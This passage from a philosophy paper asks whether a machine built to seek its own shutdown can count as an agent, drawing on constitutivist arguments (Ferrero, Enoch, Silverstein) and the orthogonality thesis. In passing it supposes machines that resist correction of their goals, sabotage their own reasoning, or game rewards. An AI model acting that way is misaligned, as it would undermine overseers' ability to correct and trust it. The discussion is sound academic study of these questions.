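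Many people pursue goals whose success they will never observe. Someone who buys life insurance wants her children to have money after her death, and although she won't see it arrive, she can find out beforehand which insurers pay. A shutdown-seeking machine can likewise inspect the wiring or watch operators switch off other machines. It can't learn from its own successes, which is a handicap, since a learner like AIXI would come to doubt every shutdown method it had tried and survived. But this doubt would be a mistake about the world, and the goal would remain coherent.

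### A goal the agent would drop on reflection

A machine that wants shutdown might still give up that goal if it reflected on it. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, discusses a similar objection to the idea of a paperclip-making superintelligence, an AI vastly superior to people in intellect. According to the objection, such an AI should be able to reconsider whether its goals are sensible, as people can, and should then recognise that endlessly making paperclips isn't worthwhile. Dung replies that the AI would probably have this ability but might have no motive to change its goal, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips. The same reasoning applies to a machine that wants shutdown.

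This explains why a machine might never revise its goal, but a constitutivist wants to know what the machine would conclude if it examined the goal properly. Dung accepts that people often reflect on their final goals and change them. He suggests a machine's final goal may be more like the human drives for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. The comparison partly helps the constitutivist. A hunger striker can't get rid of her hunger, but she can refuse to eat because she cares more about something else. A reflective machine could likewise refuse to act on its wish for shutdown if it had a goal it ranked higher. Conitzer's machine also wants to be helpful, but it ranks helpfulness below shutdown. So if the machine judges by its own goals, as Street's coherent eccentrics do, reflection will probably leave it wanting shutdown, whether or not its designers installed the goal.

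The constitutivist might answer that the machine has overlooked the value of agency. But Ferrero's account doesn't guarantee that reflection would reveal such a value. He warns that agency need not be stable under reflection, even though reflecting is an exercise of it. An agent can ask whether she has reason to remain one and may find that she has none.

### Enoch's shmagent

A constitutivist can accept that the machine is coherent and still deny that it is an agent, on the grounds that agents value their agency. This reply would answer all four test cases, but it is open to Enoch's objection.

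In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), Enoch grants constitutivists their account of what makes something an agent and the norms they derive from it, but asks why anyone should be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein, 2015) explains the problem with an example from chess. The correct move for a player is the one most likely to lead to checkmate, but if the building is about to collapse, she should leave the board. The standards of chess settle what she should do only if she has a reason to be playing. Enoch thinks the standards of agency work the same way. His shmagent lacks whatever feature makes something an agent and is happy without it. Constitutivists can tell it only that it has a reason to follow the standards of agency if it has a reason to be an agent.

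Ferrero doubts that something wholly indifferent to the standards of agency could behave much like an agent. He illustrates this with a joke in which a man explains the telegraph as a long dog that wags its tail in Springfield when you pat its head in Boston, then says the radio works the same way but without the dog.

Constitutivists who deny that the shutdown-seeking machine is an agent make it much easier to imagine Enoch's shmagent, a being that resembles an agent but lacks the aim that agency is said to require. The machine plans, weighs evidence and explains its choices, and it lacks only the wish to continue. If agency requires that wish, the machine is a shmagent, and Goldstein and Robinson have described roughly how someone might try to build one.

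Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, argues that such beings would have reasons. He imagines intelligent, well-informed Martians who act only on beliefs and desires, never on the universal principles that Korsgaard thinks agency requires. When they deliberate, they judge which facts count in favour of each option and how strongly. Leffler thinks that these facts are reasons for them, or so similar to reasons that one theory should explain both. A theory that derives all reasons from agency would then leave some out. The machine in the earned case also seems to weigh reasons, since it would count the operators' record of keeping promises in favour of translating, and the strength of the safe against trying to break in.

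### Leaving agency by its own standards

Ferrero doesn't discuss machines, but his remarks on suicide suggest that constitutivists can count a shutdown-seeking system as an agent. He writes that someone who asks whether to end her agency "is not a shmagent". She meets the standards of agency while she considers the question, because she is trying to find out whether there is a good enough reason to end it. If she decides to go ahead, she has to choose effective means and see the decision through, so the end of her agency is the culmination of exercising it. She relies on the standards of agency to decide whether to go on in her particular circumstances, and never questions whether they bind her.

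Ferrero adds that a person could stop being an agent without dying, for example by entering a permanent coma or becoming a "wanton", a creature that simply acts on its desires. Some agents might even find such an existence attractive and try to bring it about.

The machine in the earned case behaves much like the person Ferrero describes. It checks its translations, considers whether the operators are trustworthy, changes its plan if they aren't, and still has to use the switch correctly when it reaches it. Ferrero imagines a person responding to her circumstances, whereas the machine would choose shutdown in almost any circumstances. Its attitude to continuing is therefore more sweeping, but the machine is not indifferent to the standards of agency. A machine indifferent to them wouldn't care whether its method of getting shut down worked, and we would have little reason to say that it was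 seeking shutdown.

Enoch also suggests that a shmagent might take part in agency half-heartedly, without accepting its aims. The shutdown-seeking machine can look like this, since it works only to be shut down. Ferrero compares such participation to being forced at gunpoint to go through the motions of chess. The person is only pretending to play, but pretending is itself something only an agent can do. The machine may likewise not care about the documents it translates, but it is entirely serious about earning its shutdown.

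Silverstein goes further and denies that agency is inescapable. He can leave his office only by doing something in it, such as standing up, but this doesn't make the office inescapable. He argues that the important fact is instead that only agents have reasons for action. An agent can ask whether to remain one, as people do whenever they consider taking a nap, having a general anaesthetic or getting drunk, and the standards of agency determine the answer. Something that isn't an agent can't have a reason to become one, just as a sleeping person can't wake up for a reason.

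On Silverstein's view, the standards of agency can favour leaving agency. Suppose that every action aimed at pleasure and the correct action was whichever brought the agent most pleasure. People who pursue pleasure too deliberately often get less of it, so an agent might sometimes do best to stop pursuing anything. He also mentions someone who jumps on a grenade to save comrades.

Enoch thinks that a standard that made it sensible for some agents to give up their agency would undermine itself. Silverstein replies that the standard's authority doesn't depend on agency being good. It binds people because they are agents, just as a country's tax law binds its residents even if it makes emigrating sensible for some of them.

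Neither defence of constitutivism relies on claim 3, that every agent must value its continued agency. The standards still have authority over someone deliberating about whether to stop being an agent for good, but she can decide to stop without violating them. Silverstein says explicitly that the standards won't always favour remaining an agent. Ferrero leaves open whether a particular constitutivist theory could show that agents always have reason to continue. He also quotes the philosopher David Wiggins, who thinks that people need reasons to opt out of continuing their mental life, but not to opt into it. This would create a presumption in favour of continuing, but Wiggins calls it instinctive, and a machine might have no such instinct.

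### Thin agency or thick agency

Constitutivists who want to keep claim 3 have to say what kind of agent it covers. If it covers thin agents, which use their information to choose means to their goals, shutdown-seeking machines are counterexamples. By Armstrong's rough test for goals, if something ends up making ice cream from very different starting positions, we can assume that it wants to make ice cream. Shutdown needs a stricter test, because a badly built machine that always crashes also ends up off. The machine would also have to change its methods to suit the situation, opening the safe if it has the code and translating documents if it doesn't. A machine that did this would be a thin agent, but it wouldn't value its continued agency or rank its agency above its other goals, so claims 3 and 4 would be false of thin agents.

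If the constitutivist claim covers only thick agents, which can reflect on their goals and act for reasons they endorse, many simple machines are no longer counterexamples. But a machine that examined its goal of being shut down and endorsed it would still be one. To exclude it, a constitutivist has to add that a thick agent also values its continued agency, and needs an independent reason for adding this.

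Chess shows what such a reason could look like. We attribute the aim of checkmate to chess players because it explains things we couldn't otherwise explain, such as why a player gives up a rook to expose the enemy king. It is hard to find anything about agents that only a concern for their continued agency would explain. The machine's goal explains why it plans and looks after its abilities, and its commitment to good reasoning explains why it checks its evidence. Most agents avoid death, but some don't. If agents had to value their continued agency, the person who jumps on the grenade might stop counting as an agent just as she made the most important decision of her life, which none of the constitutivists discussed earlier accepts.

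Without an independent reason to accept it, the claim that every agent must value its agency is true only by definition, which leaves open why the machine should care about being an "agent" in that sense. Ferrero's defence doesn't help here, because he claims only that agency under the general concept is inescapable, not agency under any particular philosopher's conception of it. He says that a shmagent who rejects one philosopher's richer conception is objecting to that conception and not to constitutivism.

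Leffler defends constitutivists against another critic, Tiffany, who accuses them of equivocating between a minimal and a richer kind of agency. Leffler replies that constitutivists can hold that the only relevant kind is rich from the start, so assuming a thinner kind begs the question. This is a fair reply to Tiffany. But a machine that reflects on its goal of being shut down and endorses it could meet the other conditions for rich agency. The remaining disagreement is whether an agent must also value its agency, and constitutivists need to argue for that condition.

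### Defective agents

A constitutivist can avoid these difficulties by accepting the machine as an agent, but a defective one. Constitutivists already accept that people can be defective agents. Ferrero mentions people who give in to temptation, and people who meet the demands of agency reluctantly because those demands are hard work. These failings don't show that the standards of agency are optional. The machine might likewise fall short of a standard that requires it to value its agency.

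We can test whether the machine is coherent by comparing it with a weak-willed person. A man who has decided to stop drinking and then pours himself another glass acts against his own judgement. He breaks a standard he accepts, which is to do what he has decided is best. The machine that earns its shutdown meets that standard, because it judges shutdown to be best and works steadily towards it. To "correct" the machine, someone would have to replace its goal, and it would probably resist.

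This isn't conclusive. A cruel person may also see nothing wrong with what he does and resist correction, yet constitutivists want to say that he is failing as an agent. But they offer arguments for this. Korsgaard, for example, argues that he has to value his own humanity and therefore other people's. To call the machine defective, they need a similar argument that something the machine is already committed to requires it to value its continued agency. Smith's account of the ideal agent is the most developed attempt, and it relies on the disputed requirement that an ideal agent make sure it stays ideal.

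Korsgaard, as Ferrero reports, describes another possible defect, in which agents are committed to their own unity as agents only conditionally. The machine might seem to have this defect, reasoning well only as long as doing so brings shutdown closer. If its operators switch off any machine that starts producing nonsense, the quickest way for it to get shut down is to damage its own reasoning. But Ferrero accepts Derek Parfit's point that it can be rational to make oneself irrational for a while, for instance so that threats no longer work. The machine reaches its decision by reasoning correctly about means and ends, and it follows the standards of agency until the damage is done. Ferrero says that we shouldn't confuse a decision to give up agency for good reasons with the conditional commitment that Korsgaard criticises.

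A shutdown-seeking machine can be defective in ordinary ways. For example, it might keep pressing a disconnected button. That would be a failure by its own standards, but a better-designed machine could avoid it and still seek shutdown.

### Any goal with any level of intelligence

A related idea in AI research is the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom proposed in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Armstrong defends a narrower version, partly against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent AI would have to be moral. He gives the example of A. Kornai, who used Gewirth's argument as a starting point for work on AI morality.

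Armstrong argues that the orthogonality thesis is very hard to deny. Someone who thinks that no highly capable agent could have a certain goal has to believe that a strongly motivated society with huge resources and a million years would fail to design one. He also points out that an agent built around a utility function plans and predicts the same way whatever the function is. A designer could therefore replace a function that values paperclips with one that values shutdown.

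His defence doesn't straightforwardly cover shutdown, however. He says the thesis is false if taken literally, and he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient. An agent with that goal wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent. Similar worries apply to an agent that wants to be shut down. Goldstein and Robinson's barrier deals with the first worry, since the machine stays capable for as long as it can't reach the switch. Its designers could deal with the second by training its abilities while the switch is out of reach. In the immediate case, the agent might exist only briefly, but a counterexample only requires that such an agent be possible.

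Armstrong also appeals to AIXI, which can pursue any measurable goal that designers turn into a reward. The example fits shutdown poorly, because a machine can't collect a reward once it is off, and if its rewards were negative, AIXI would choose shutdown only to escape them.

In another of his arguments, he imagines a single AI made of two parts, an agent that values its survival above everything and a "gun wielder" that threatens to destroy the agent unless it pursues a chosen goal. The argument works better if the threat is replaced with a promise of shutdown. A shutdown-seeking agent wouldn't be moved by the threat, but it would pursue the goal to get the promised shutdown, as in the case where the agent must earn its shutdown.

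According to Dung, anyone who wants to undermine the orthogonality thesis has to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Someone defending claim 3 could try to show that nothing learns to plan and reason well unless it values its own continuation. Dung thinks current AI research gives some reason to doubt that goals constrain abilities in this way. Reinforcement learning can train systems to excel at maximising almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some video game programs have learned to move in circles indefinitely because doing so earned points.

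Dung notes that the reward must not be too sparse, and that nobody yet knows whether very broad abilities can develop under a wide variety of rewards. Both limits matter for shutdown, which a machine can achieve at most once per run. Its designers would probably have to reward other things along the way, and it might come to value those instead, as Marklund and colleagues warn. These problems would make such a machine harder to train, but they don't show that it is impossible.

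Armstrong's thesis, if true, doesn't refute every constitutivist. By intelligence, he means the ability to achieve goals effectively, which requires only thin agency. His thesis conflicts with the claim that every capable agent must value its agency, but not with the claim that an agent that doesn't is defective. A constitutivist can accept that an agent could have any goal and still say that some goals are mistakes.

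Dung makes a similar point about moral internalism, the view that nobody sincerely judges that she ought to do something without having some motivation or reason to do it. He argues that internalism doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence that knew what was right would be motivated to do it, because internalism only restricts what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would say that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung remarks "is not comforting". A constitutivist who refuses to call the shutdown-seeking machine an agent likewise changes only how we describe it, since it would still translate its documents and press the switch.
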